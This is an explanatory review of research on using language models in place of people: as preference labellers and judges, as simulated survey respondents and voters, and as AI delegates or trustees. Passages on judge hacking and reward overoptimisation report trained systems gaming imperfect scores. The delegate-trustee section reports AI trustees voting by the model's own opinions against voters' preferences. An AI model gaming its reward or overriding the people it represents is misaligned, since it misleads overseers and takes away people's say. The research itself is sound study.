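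Models that scored higher on risk-taking in the surveys gave riskier advice about the dilemmas and preferred riskier advice when they compared two replies. Their answers to the lottery questions predicted neither. People showed the same pattern in the advice they preferred, but not in the advice they wrote. Five models released after the main data collection roughly fitted the trend, so a short survey can give a developer some idea of how cautious a new model's advice will be.

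When the stakes were small, many models treated lotteries as arithmetic problems and chose the option with the higher average payoff. Matching people's choices between lotteries therefore gives a researcher little assurance about a model's advice on careers or health, even though exact probabilities and payoffs make lotteries look like the more rigorous test. Fish and colleagues measured the models' own preferences and did not ask them to play particular people, so their results show which models are more cautious than others, but not whether any of them would choose as people do. The advice also depended on the model's appetite for risk, and the asker's appetite for risk had no detectable effect.

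In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and added that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who values the currencies equally would choose the 12, so this preference is not evidence that people like Tenits better. Both models still favoured Tenits in their own choices, about as strongly as when the report said that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas. The tendency weakened when following it cost money, but did not disappear.

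The models also copied reported attitudes to losses, and the size of the reported sample, 43 people or 10,583, made almost no difference. After reading a scientific abstract that reported strong loss aversion, GPT-4o gave losses 1.79 times as much weight as gains. The figure was 1.04 after an abstract that reported hardly any loss aversion, and 1.09 with no abstract. The prompt included an instruction to use only the information provided, which explains some of this effect. The two models are also well out of date, and the reports were in their prompts, not their training data.

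If models learn from training text in a similar way, they could reproduce a published effect because they have learned the conclusion, then apply that conclusion where the effect's cause is missing. They could also learn wrong conclusions. The two abstracts summarised reviews that disagree. One estimated that people weight losses almost twice as much as gains. The other, which Yechiam co-wrote, reanalysed the same data and found almost no difference for gambles with equal gains and losses. If a model had learned the wrong conclusion, its answers would still match the results of the experiments that supported that conclusion.

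## Using model verdicts as preference labels in training

A direct way to test model-made labels is to train on them. AlpacaFarm (2023) trained systems on both human and simulated labels and had people judge the results. In its simulator, GPT-4 agreed with human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

### How AlpacaFarm imitated its raters

Dubois and colleagues built 13 simulated raters, five using GPT-4, four using ChatGPT and four using Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The raters' prompts differed in format and number of worked examples, and two told GPT-4 to prefer long or short outputs. The pool of simulated raters agreed with the majority vote of three people about as often as another person did, and the best single GPT-4 prompt agreed slightly more often, at 68%.

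The researchers chose 16 human raters from 34 applicants based on how well they agreed with the researchers' own choices on a test, and dropped one person whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. That person may have been clicking at random, but dropping people who disagree with a model raises its measured agreement with the remaining raters.

The researchers compared individual verdicts with the majority of three others from the same source, and found that a single GPT-4 prompt differed 10% of the time and people 35%. GPT-4's greater consistency affected training. Systems trained on human labels improved as they optimised the reward model harder, but past a certain point their outputs got worse. This decline never appeared with GPT-4's labels, so a developer using them would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. The decline returned when the researchers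 flipped a quarter of the labels at random, and was strongest when they also used all 13 raters. They suggest that inconsistent labels produce a less accurate reward model, which gives training more errors to exploit.

The simulated raters had some biases of their own, such as often preferring whichever output came first, so the researchers randomised the order. They also shared some preferences with people. People chose the longer output 62% of the time and simulated raters 64%, and both favoured lists. A developer may not want even an accurate copy of these preferences. When the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of 16 outputs, the average length rose from 278 to 570 characters.

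In the most direct test of substitution, people compared the trained systems' outputs with those of Davinci003.

| Source of the preference labels | People preferred the trained system |
|---|---|
| None (before preference training) | 44% |
| 13 simulated raters with flipped labels | 43% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| People | 55% |

GPT-4's labels produced about half the improvement that human labels did, and labels from the raters designed to resemble people produced none. Inconsistency alone can't explain this, because the human labels were nearly as inconsistent as those of the 13 raters, yet they produced the best system. Randomly flipping labels may destroy information that real disagreement preserves. Each percentage is uncertain by a couple of points, and a current model would probably give better labels than the 2023 GPT-4 did.

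### A simulated user who was easy to please

AlpacaFarm was designed to compare training methods, and its ranking of 11 systems almost matched the ranking based on human labels and judgments, with a correlation of 0.98. A more recent attempt to choose a method by simulation was less successful.

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had GPT-4o summarise Wikipedia articles. Participants edited each summary to suit an audience, such as young children or busy managers. Two methods tried to learn a participant's style from these edits so that the next summary would need less editing, and a third method learned nothing. When GPT-4o played the participants, both learning methods outperformed the third after a single article and then stopped improving.

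In a study with 30 participants, showing GPT-4o their previous edits as examples brought no significant improvement. The other learning method, which kept a list of inferred preferences, did bring an improvement, but only eight people used it and they mostly deleted sentences. The researchers therefore distrusted that result and concluded that neither method offered a benefit.

The researchers describe the simulated styles as more extreme and more consistent than the human ones. Summaries edited for children averaged 157 tokens (words or parts of words) when GPT-4o edited them and 88 when people did. A method can learn an exaggerated, uniform style from one example, much as a reward model can easily learn the verdicts of a single GPT-4 prompt. The researchers tested only one model, and their human sample was small because more than half of the 76 people they recruited dropped out or were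 excluded. Still, a simulated user can be misleadingly easy to learn from, and a simple agreement rate would not reveal this.

### Model judges in 2025 and 2026

Published training methods have moved further towards AI feedback since AlpacaFarm. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how researchers build training data, reports that recent work increasingly uses language models as judges to score or compare outputs. In some methods, the model in training judges its own outputs. In others, a judge assesses each step of a solution or each sentence of a reply instead of the whole. The survey covers published methods, so it is a better guide to research practice than to how many of a company's labels come from models.

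Song lists several known biases. Judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and answers from models of their own family. Developers can correct for length, swap the order of the two answers, or use a judge from another family. Some combine several different judges to average out their individual errors.

These corrections work best when the developer already knows what should not affect the verdict. Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their quality, so any change in the verdict is an error. Developers have no comparable check for whether a model overrates apologies, because an apology sometimes does make a message better.

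AlpacaFarm also had the advantage of labels from models much more capable than the one in training. Dubois and colleagues point out that developers of a state-of-the-art model can't rely on this. They have to use a judge that is weaker than the trained model or about as capable, and it may share that model's blind spots.

### What happens to a 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of the delivery firm's customers prefer a message with an apology and 40% prefer it without. Under the Bradley–Terry model, human labels produce a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A model judge that picks the majority's choice 95% of the time produces a gap of 2.94, more than seven times as large. The judge's labels rank the two messages correctly, but the size of the gap reflects how consistently the judge picks the same message rather than how many customers prefer it.

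| People who prefer the apology | Gap from human labels | Gap from the judge's labels | Judge's gap after flipping a quarter of its labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 2.94 | 0.97 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.94 | 0.97 |

Randomly flipping labels, as in AlpacaFarm, reduces the gap but doesn't restore the difference between contested and clear pairs, because it affects every pair equally and real disagreement is concentrated on contested ones.

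The gap matters because it determines how strongly training favours one message. If β is the strength of the usual penalty for straying from the model's earlier behaviour, the best possible trained model satisfies a standard formula, which Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use as their starting point. For two messages it becomes

odds of apologising after training = odds before training × e^(gap/β).

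If the assistant apologised half the time before training, the results for the 60/40 split are as follows.

| Penalty strength β | Apologises after training on human labels | Apologises after training on the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 99.7% |
| 0.1 | 98% | almost 100% |

With a strong penalty, training on human labels leaves the assistant as divided as its customers, while training on the judge's labels nearly eliminates the message the minority prefers. With a weak penalty, both sets of labels nearly eliminate it. Human labels therefore preserve disagreement only if the rest of the training does too. A developer who collects several human labels for each pair but keeps only the majority vote loses some of the same information as one who uses a consistent model.

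Even a complete record of how many people prefer each option omits how much they care. Shirali and colleagues imagine three equally large groups of readers. One strongly favours long summaries, another strongly favours short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Readers are more satisfied on average with long or short summaries, but a medium summary beats either in about 50.3% of comparisons, so standard training ranks it first. The researchers prove that anonymous labels can't reveal which option has the highest average value. Human labels already have this problem, but a model judge that reliably picked the majority's choice would make it worse by making a 50.3% preference look overwhelming.

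### Judging where people disagree

Model judges don't always identify the majority's choice, and they do worse on contested cases. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human judgments per item on replies to open-ended requests. Most preference datasets have only a few, which makes it hard to distinguish a divided public from one careless rater. The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from 56 language models, six highly ranked reward models and four model judges. All three kinds of scores tracked human ratings less closely when people disagreed or when the replies were of similar quality.

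Some of this drop would occur even with an excellent judge, because when replies are nearly equal in quality, there is little variation to predict and chance accounts for more of it. But developers still need labels for such pairs, which may be common. Jiang and colleagues also found that different models often give very similar replies. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the replies compared it to a river and most of the others to a weaver. If a developer generates pairs from models this similar, the judge will often have to choose between replies that differ only slightly.

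One possible solution is to have the judge predict the split instead of naming a winner. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained judges to state the probability p that a randomly chosen rater would prefer reply B. In their most successful method, each training pair has just one rater's choice y, which is 1 for B and 0 for A, and the judge's reward is

1 − (p − y)².

If 60% of raters prefer B, a judge that always predicts 60% gets an average reward of 0.76, while one that always predicts 95% gets about 0.64. Predicting the true percentage gets the highest average reward, so a judge can learn to predict how raters split even when each pair has only one label. With the same annotation budget, collecting one label per pair worked better than collecting ten labels for each of a tenth as many pairs.

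For Gemma 2, a small Google model, training reduced the typical error in the predicted split from about 33 to 28 percentage points. Rescaling an untrained judge's confidence reduced it to 29, so most of the improvement didn't require the new method. A more basic limitation is that the raters were Gemini 2.5 Flash playing a variety of characters, not people, so the judge learned how one model's verdicts vary with the character it plays. Simulated answers usually vary less than people's. The trained judge agreed with human verdicts on a separate dataset 73% of the time, but that tested its choice of winner, not its predicted split. The same method could use real people's labels.

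### Models compared with crowd workers

The best argument for model labels is that human labels are often poor. Developers rarely have careful experts compare every pair of outputs, and paid crowd workers may be tired, hurried or confused by the instructions.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies. One task was to decide whether a passage from a United Nations speech presented climate change as a security threat. The annotators were 13 language models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers, who are PhD students in political science. All of them applied the same written rules, and the researchers had no training or discussion beforehand.

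The models agreed with the researchers more than the crowd workers did in 11 of the 14 tasks. The models' average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.329 and the crowd workers' was 0.199, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Both figures are low partly because half of the 20 texts in each task were ones the models had disagreed on most. On the full sets of 100 texts, nearly all the models agreed with the researchers about as well as the researchers agreed with one another.

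Different models were also much more likely to disagree about a text when the researchers had disagreed about it. Repeated runs of one model were a less dependable signal of that disagreement. Over ten runs, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 41% of the texts that divided the researchers and 11% of the others. For the larger Gemma 3 model, the figures were 2% and 1%. A developer who wants labels to show which pairs are contested should therefore use several models instead of running one many times.

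The researchers drafted the written rules with help from GPT-5.5, which could have made the rules slightly easier for models to follow. Three people are also a small group to use as the standard. But the study gives good reason not to assume that ordinary human labels are more accurate than a model's.

But classifying a text differs from stating a preference. Whether a speech presents climate change as a security threat depends on a definition, and a better definition can settle disputes. When Nakamura and colleagues clarified the rules for one task, agreement among the researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and most recent models agreed with them more too. A clearer definition can't settle whether a customer likes apologies. Someone who prefers the shorter message hasn't misapplied a rule, so disagreeing with the other raters doesn't make them wrong.

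The study is therefore good evidence for feedback in which a model checks outputs against a written rule. It offers much less support for feedback in which a model predicts what people prefer, because a crowd worker who applies a rule badly can still report their own preference accurately.

### When a human label is not a preference

Some human labels may not express preferences at all. Decades of research show that people sometimes answer survey questions without a settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found similar behaviour in two datasets of human ratings of AI conversations and requests.

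One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rated the harmfulness of two differently worded versions of the same request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0. These are extreme cases, but inconsistency was common. When people rated the harmfulness of two requests with the same meaning, their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of pairs.

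More consistent raters also judged requests more harmful, by about 13 points on average. When the researchers removed the less consistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. Deciding whose labels to keep may therefore change what an AI system learns to refuse, even though it can look like routine data cleaning.

The scale itself could explain part of the link between consistency and severity, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing raters also leaves a smaller group, whose majority can differ from the full group's by chance. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the remaining labels would train a better reward model.

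These results seem to favour replacing human judgments with model verdicts. If a person's rating of a greeting can be anything from 10 to 100, a model's failure to match it is not a defect. A model can also apply one standard to a hundred thousand requests, whereas a human rater would get tired. This is an advantage when the developer can state and defend the standard.

On balance, though, the results count against a model that is supposed to predict people, because its developers have to check it against human labels that may change. A model's greater consistency doesn't solve this. A judge that always picked the longer reply would be perfectly consistent, but its verdicts would still be weak evidence of what people value. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their concern to model judges for this reason.

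The researchers propose questioning people more carefully by repeating some items, varying the wording and tracking which answers stay the same. A model could help find items that people answer inconsistently, but it can't supply a preference that nobody has formed.

### The best of 1,000 outputs

Training creates a further problem even when preferences are stable and the predictor is good. Suppose a reward model's score equals an output's true quality plus an independent error, and that quality and error have the same variance. This score predicts quality fairly well. The better of two random outputs gets the higher score 75% of the time, and the errors average zero.

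Now the developer generates 1,000 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. AlpacaFarm used the same procedure with 1,024 outputs. If quality and error both follow a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 scores will typically be about 3.24 standard deviations above the average score. The score varies √2 times as much as quality alone, so in standard deviations of quality the winner scores about

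3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.6.

Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of this lead, or 2.3, is error. Because both quality and error can raise a score, the output the developer keeps is usually both good and overrated. Its score is much too high, even though the scores were accurate on average across all 1,000 outputs.

True quality still rises by 2.3 standard deviations out of a possible 3.24. Averaging the judgments of four people with independent errors would raise the gain to about 2.9. Asking the same model four times would leave it at 2.3 if the model made the same error each time. People also share some errors, such as a preference for longer responses, so the gain from a real panel would be less than 2.9.

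An imperfect score therefore doesn't necessarily make outputs worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that the effect depends on whether the errors favour particular kinds of output that training can learn to produce. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs.

| Output | How often the model produces it | True acceptability | Score |
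|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score overrates only the third output, which is rare. If the developer draws two different outputs at random, the better one scores higher 92% of the time, so a test on such pairs would give little warning of the problem. Choosing the highest-scoring of four outputs raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.84, because the first output is usually chosen. But among 100 outputs, the third will probably appear at least once, and it is chosen whenever it does, so average acceptability falls to 0.47.

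Experiments show the same rise and fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the best-known one, which Leo Gao and his co-authors published in 2023. They used a fixed reward model in place of human raters and trained a second reward model on its labels. As they optimised the second model's score, the first model's score rose and then declined. This setup measured "true" quality cheaply, but it relied on a model's scores rather than human judgments.

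Newer model judges have the same weakness. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained systems on the verdicts of small judges and used a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to evaluate the systems. The systems eventually earned very high scores from the judges they trained with, but the larger model's ratings collapsed for those whose judges gave verdicts without reasoning first. Judges that reasoned first were harder to exploit. Their systems reached higher peak ratings from the larger model but also got worse as training continued.

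This can happen even without disagreement about values. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) used school maths problems, which have definite answers. Model judges without special training were easy to exploit, and the outputs that fooled them were ordinary wrong solutions, with no tricks or hidden instructions. Other imperfect training scores can fail in the same way. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports that a legal reasoning model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points while its training score rose. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

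The replicated experiments can't rule out such failures. Researchers wrote the messages to test ideas about people, and the model only had to predict the responses. Nobody had searched thousands of messages for the ones the model would overrate. A developer who wants to know whether a labeller is safe to train on therefore has to test it on the outputs that training produces, including those from late in training, and compare its verdicts with new human judgments.

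## Predicting what stakeholders would choose

Predicting stakeholder choices, the other proposed use of models, covers three tasks that need different evidence.

Suppose the delivery firm is considering replacing doorstep delivery with lockers in a village where it has 100 customers. It could use a model to estimate how many would vote for lockers, to predict how one customer, Dana, would vote, or to cast Dana's vote for her. The firm can test an estimate of the total against the result of a real vote, but it has to test predictions about individuals against those individuals' own votes and check that they are more accurate than a simple guess. To cast Dana's vote, the firm also needs her authorization, however accurate the model is.

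A model can estimate the total accurately but predict individuals badly, or the reverse. Suppose 48 of the 100 customers favour lockers. A model that misclassifies 30 supporters and 30 opponents still predicts 48 votes in favour, although it is wrong about 60 people. Another model classifies 90 people correctly, but its ten errors are all opponents classified as supporters, so it predicts 58 votes in favour and wrongly forecasts a majority for lockers.

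### Policy choices in Brazil

Supporters of augmented democracy want to give each citizen a software agent with information about their views. Citizens could then influence many policies separately instead of choosing between parties with fixed platforms. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests how well language models make the predictions such agents would need. The thesis chapter with these tests first appeared as a paper in 2024, so the models are old.

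The data came from a website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. It showed visitors pairs of proposals from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and asked which they preferred. For example, a visitor might choose between investment in renewable energy and a stronger programme of subsidised pharmacies. The 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices among 67 proposals, an average of about 33 each.

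To test predictions about individuals, the researchers fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the participants. The models then predicted the other half's choices from facts such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The most accurate, Llama 2, was right 76.7% of the time, and three others about 70%.

The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models did better in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the bundle rule makes no prediction. But the bundle rule is a weak baseline because it ignores how popular each proposal is, so a forecaster might beat it just by learning which proposals nearly everyone likes.

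The test of collective preferences used each proposal's win rate, the share of its pairings in which people chose it. Win rates from a random 5% of the participants, about 13 people, explained roughly 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding a model's predictions for about 50 more people raised this to about 75%. With a sample of 25%, or about 67 people, adding predictions raised it by only 7 to 10 percentage points. The models helped mainly when the sample was smaller than about 30% of the group, or 80 people.

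The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 some of a person's votes along with their demographics and had it predict that person's missing votes. This improved the collective estimate even more than adding predicted people did. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that a person's own choices carry information that demographics lack, which fits the earlier finding that models predict individuals best on political attitudes.

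These results support using a model to extend a small sample of real votes, at least within one group and one set of policies. They don't show how well the method would estimate the views of Brazilians in general, because the researchers treated the 267 volunteers as the whole population. All six models predicted left-wing participants better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than people without a degree. In some cases, models gave consistent answers less than 70% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals.

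### A million voters with the same mistake

Win rates can't show whether a model is too ready to approve of policies in general. Every choice between two proposals has one winner and one loser, so win rates average about 50% whatever the model predicts. This bias matters in a yes-or-no vote, where it can change the outcome.

Suppose 48% of a large population supports a policy, but the model leans 5 points towards yes, so each simulated voter has a 53% chance of supporting it. If n voters respond independently and each says yes with probability p, the standard error, which measures how far the result typically strays by chance, is

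√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 simulated voters and 0.05 points with 1,000,000, so the larger simulation will almost certainly give a result very close to 53%.

| Voters | Standard error (points) | Typical distance from the true 48% (points) | Chance of a "no" majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 simulated | 1.6 | 5.2 | 3% |
| 1,000,000 simulated | 0.05 | 5.0 | Almost 0% |
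| 100 real people | 5.0 | 5.0 | 62% |
| 1,000 real people | 1.6 | 1.6 | 89% |

A thousand times as many simulated voters barely reduces the total error, and makes the wrong majority more certain. A random sample of just 100 real people is typically as close to the truth as the million simulated voters, and it usually gets the majority right. (Real polls can have shared errors too, for example if opponents of a policy are less willing to answer, so the last two rows describe an ideal sample.)

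Giving each simulated voter a different life story helps only if the model's errors differ from one story to the next and cancel out. Combining several models may not help much either. In the Brazilian study, a majority vote among the models was no more accurate than single models, perhaps because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

A shared lean matters most when the vote is close, which is also when decision-makers are most likely to want a forecast.

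### Simulating a citizens' assembly

Chatbots constantly face questions of value, such as what to say to someone who asks about abortion, and technology companies mostly decide the answers. *사회적가치도입을위한제안* (Leike, 2023), a Korean translation of Jan Leike's March 2023 proposal for importing society's values, suggests having language models imitate a mini-public. A mini-public is a small, randomly selected group of citizens who learn about an issue, discuss it and reach a decision. The models would simulate the discussion as well as the vote. Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, presented the idea as his own, not as the company's plan.

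Developers would first collect difficult questions of value and pay people from varied backgrounds to discuss them. AI assistants would help these people find information, and each person would write a page or two about the experiences and beliefs behind their views. Developers would then train a model on the recorded discussions to argue and decide like someone with a given background. Copies of the model with different backgrounds would debate each new question, and a vote or compromise would decide the answer.

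The main reason to simulate is scale. Leike estimated that a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can take weeks or months. People could use one to write the principles an AI system should follow, but they could not convene one for each of the millions of judgments involved in applying them. A simulated mini-public might take minutes. Leike imagined a button beside every ChatGPT reply that lets a user contest it and start a simulated debate, which the user can read or join. If the simulated group disagreed with the reply, the case could go to human reviewers. He wanted people to keep making the important decisions and to use simulation as a cheap approximation for the rest.

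Replicated experiments offer little evidence that language models could predict what a mini-public would choose. In most of these experiments, people read a message alone and respond immediately, whereas members of a mini-public learn from one another and may change their minds or form an opinion for the first time. Leike thought this process was hard for the models of the time to simulate.

Leike considers three ways to test a simulation. Developers could measure how well it predicts participants' words, but exact phrasing matters little. They could ask participants how well the model represents their values. Or they could check whether simulated and real mini-publics reach the same decision, which he regards as closest to the real goal but also the most expensive. He also suggests rerunning a debate with different simulated members to see how much the decision depends on who takes part.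 That would be useful, but a bias shared by all the simulated members would persist in every rerun and make a wrong decision look robust.

He also suggests that developers could deliberately make simulated participants more willing to compromise than real people are, so that they agree more often. The result might be a sensible compromise, but it would be weaker evidence of what the people they represent would accept.

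Leike told Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that a model trained on everything a person had ever said would be quite good at predicting what that person would say about new situations. He also described finding a fair and legitimate way to elicit society's values as an important open problem, which better prediction alone would not solve.

### What OpenAI asked people

OpenAI has since tried a different approach, which starts by asking people. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it recruited more than 1,000 participants living in 19 countries. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. For each request, they ranked four possible responses by their own preferences and explained their choices.

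A language model then ranked the same responses by how well they followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The model was applying written principles, not predicting people's choices, so this figure measures how well the document, as the model interpreted it, matched people's preferences. The two tasks overlap slightly because the model's earlier training included human preference data, which OpenAI says probably influenced how it applied the Spec.

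The researchers relied partly on guesswork when they turned the rankings into proposed changes to the Spec. In one method, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes and tested whether these would bring its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher proposed changes after reading the responses, and a model judged whether participants' written explanations supported them. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the reply to take account of indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals after an internal review but did not check the final changes with the participants. A process that starts with people's real answers can therefore still end with an untested judgment about what they would accept.

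The same survey, described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), also asked people what they wanted from a good response. For each request, participants rated six suggested criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. If a user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, for example, participants wanted the reply to cite evidence from real trials and present both sides. The researchers used the ratings to score each response by the criteria it met. Language models helped tidy and merge the criteria, but the ratings came from people.

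To test the scores, the researchers showed 982 people new responses to 140 of the requests. About 70% had taken part in the original survey. When two responses had different scores, individuals preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, ordering about 75% of pairs correctly. As in the study of life stories, the group was easier to predict than its members, even though these scores came from people's explicit statements about what they value.

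Shortening the criteria can remove minority views without lowering measured accuracy. The shorter version keeps at most four highly rated criteria for each request and drops those that conflict with them. It matched the group's ranking just as well (76%), but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. They also published the full set, in which conflicts remain. For a request about polygyny in rural Senegal, the model should leave out religious commentary under one criterion and include relevant Islamic context under another.

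### Predicted votes and consent

The case for having language models cast people's votes, as well as predict them, may be strongest where people have a vote but rarely use it. Many small investors own shares through mutual funds, and the funds' managers vote at company meetings on their behalf. Some managers now let investors choose a general voting policy, but only 2% of those eligible joined a pilot run by Vanguard, a large American fund company. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI representative but does not test the idea.

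The representative would learn from each investor's background and stated views, then estimate p_i, the probability that investor i would support a resolution. If v_i is that investor's share of the fund, the fund's estimated support is the sum of v_i × p_i over all investors. The fund could divide its votes in that proportion or cast them all with the majority. The researchers also allow for rounding each probability to a yes or no before calculating the sum. If every investor had a 55% chance of supporting a resolution, the weighted sum would be 55% without rounding and 100% with it.

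Even if the predictions are accurate, critics can object that predicting someone's agreement is not the same as obtaining it. Suppose the delivery firm correctly predicts that Dana would agree to lockers and signs her up without asking. She has had no chance to refuse, to ask for a locker closer to home, or to hear from a neighbour who can't walk that far. Consent gives her control over what happens, including the right to decide differently from what was predicted. Taking part also lets people change the available options, whereas a predicted vote is limited to the question somebody else chose.

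Leike accepts much of this and lists the lack of real participation as a major drawback for the legitimacy of his own plan. The plan also relies on technology that most people don't understand. If a simulated group makes a bad decision, people can read the debate and developers can correct the system, but no person made the decision, so no one is to blame for it. Fulay and colleagues add that investors who delegate everything may lose interest in company decisions and eventually the ability to judge them.

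The best reply is that many people currently have no say. When an investor never votes, the fund's manager decides, so the investor wouldn't lose a voice by gaining an AI representative. The representative could even increase engagement by pointing out resolutions that touch on the investor's values. Leike makes a similar comparison with technology companies, which mostly decide how their chatbots behave without consulting the public. Letting people read and dispute a simulated debate would be an improvement.

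This reply is convincing when the prediction adds to people's existing rights and they can easily correct or overrule it. It is much weaker when an organisation could ask people but prefers not to. For example, if a town council normally consults residents about a new road, replacing the consultation with a simulation takes away a say they already had.

An AI representative may also reach few more investors than Vanguard's pilot did if they have to opt in. If the fund instead enrols everyone automatically, the representative would cover the majority who stay silent, but without their permission, and its predictions for them would rest largely on demographics.

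It is also unclear how many people would want such help. Gudiño-Rosero cites a 2019 survey in eight European countries in which 25% of respondents favoured letting AI make important decisions about running their country. But a candidate who promised an "AI Mayor" for Tama City, near Tokyo, received 4,013 votes in 2018 and only 516 in 2022. An AI politician for a whole city is very different from a personal representative, so these votes are weak evidence of whether people would want a personal one.

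### Delegates and trustees

Someone who authorises an AI representative still has to decide whether it should act as a delegate or a trustee. A delegate votes as the person would, while a trustee votes for what it judges to be in the person's interests, even if the person would vote the other way. Political theorists have long debated which is better. Edmund Burke defended trusteeship in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrifices his judgment to their opinion betrays them instead of serving them.

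Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles using 100 fictional American voters, each with a biography written by GPT-4o. As delegates, four language models predicted how each voter would vote on a policy. As trustees, they estimated how good a yes or a no would be for the voter, on a scale from 0 to 100, in the short and long term. In one version, if w is the weight given to the long term, the value of each vote is

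(1 − w) × short-term score + w × long-term score,

and the trustee chooses the vote with the higher value. Suppose a carbon tax scores 40 for yes and 60 for no in the short term, but 80 for yes and 50 for no in the long term. With w = 0.2, no wins by 58 to 48. With w = 0.8, yes wins by 72 to 52. Whoever sets w can therefore decide the vote without changing anything about the voter.

The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion of the policies. On contested questions, trustees that gave the most weight to the long term moved towards the model's own opinion. For example, average support for more immigration rose from 59% with delegates to 92% with trustees. The table shows how often votes on contested policies matched the model's opinion.

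| Fictional voters | Delegate | Trustee focused on the long term |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Trusteeship changed the votes of Republicans and poorer people most. A fund or government that switched from delegates to trustees could therefore shift power between groups while giving everyone the same number of votes.

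Trustees appeared to have an advantage on questions where experts largely agree, such as the safety of genetically modified food. Support for restricting carbon emissions, for example, rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the models' own opinions matched the expert consensus on all of these questions, so the experiment can't show whether the models reasoned better about the voters' interests or simply voted in line with those opinions.

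The model could matter as much as the role it is given. Acting as a trustee for the same fictional voters, Claude Sonnet opposed higher tariffs 99% of the time, while GPT-4o-mini supported them 97% of the time. Fulay and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini's answers on tariffs depended on the policy's wording, and suspect the model was not capable enough for the task. Newer models may be more stable. Because the voters were fictional, the study can't show whether the delegates predicted real people's votes correctly or whether the trustees served anyone's interests.

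A practical advantage of delegates is that people can check them. If Dana's delegate votes for lockers, she can say whether she would have done the same. If her trustee votes for lockers against her wishes, her objection doesn't prove the trustee wrong, because a trustee is supposed to disagree with her sometimes. Voters can at least remove an elected trustee at the next election, so people would need some comparable way to dismiss an AI trustee.

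The shareholder proposal combines the two roles. Its first representatives would follow investors' stated preferences, and later ones would predict how investors would vote with more time and knowledge. An investor can't easily confirm such a prediction, since she doesn't have that knowledge. Leike also points out that education often changes people's values as well as their information. A better-informed Dana might want different things, and the actual Dana might not accept her as a representative.

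It would be safer for the AI to vote as a delegate and tell the person when it thinks a different vote would better serve their interests. The shareholder proposal similarly includes explanations for unexpected votes and a chance to correct the representative. The person would keep control, but would have to give voting some of the attention that the representative was meant to save.

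## Checking model predictions against human data

Dana can check her own delegate's vote, but someone who relies on a model's answers about thousands of people usually does so to avoid asking them all. Hullman and colleagues compare three ways to work with less human data.

In validate-then-simulate, a researcher shows that a model reproduces some human results, then uses it on related questions without asking more people. In simulate-then-validate, the researcher first uses the model to pick promising ideas, then tests them with human participants. In statistical calibration, people and the model answer some of the same questions, and the researcher uses the differences between their answers to correct an estimate based on many more model answers.

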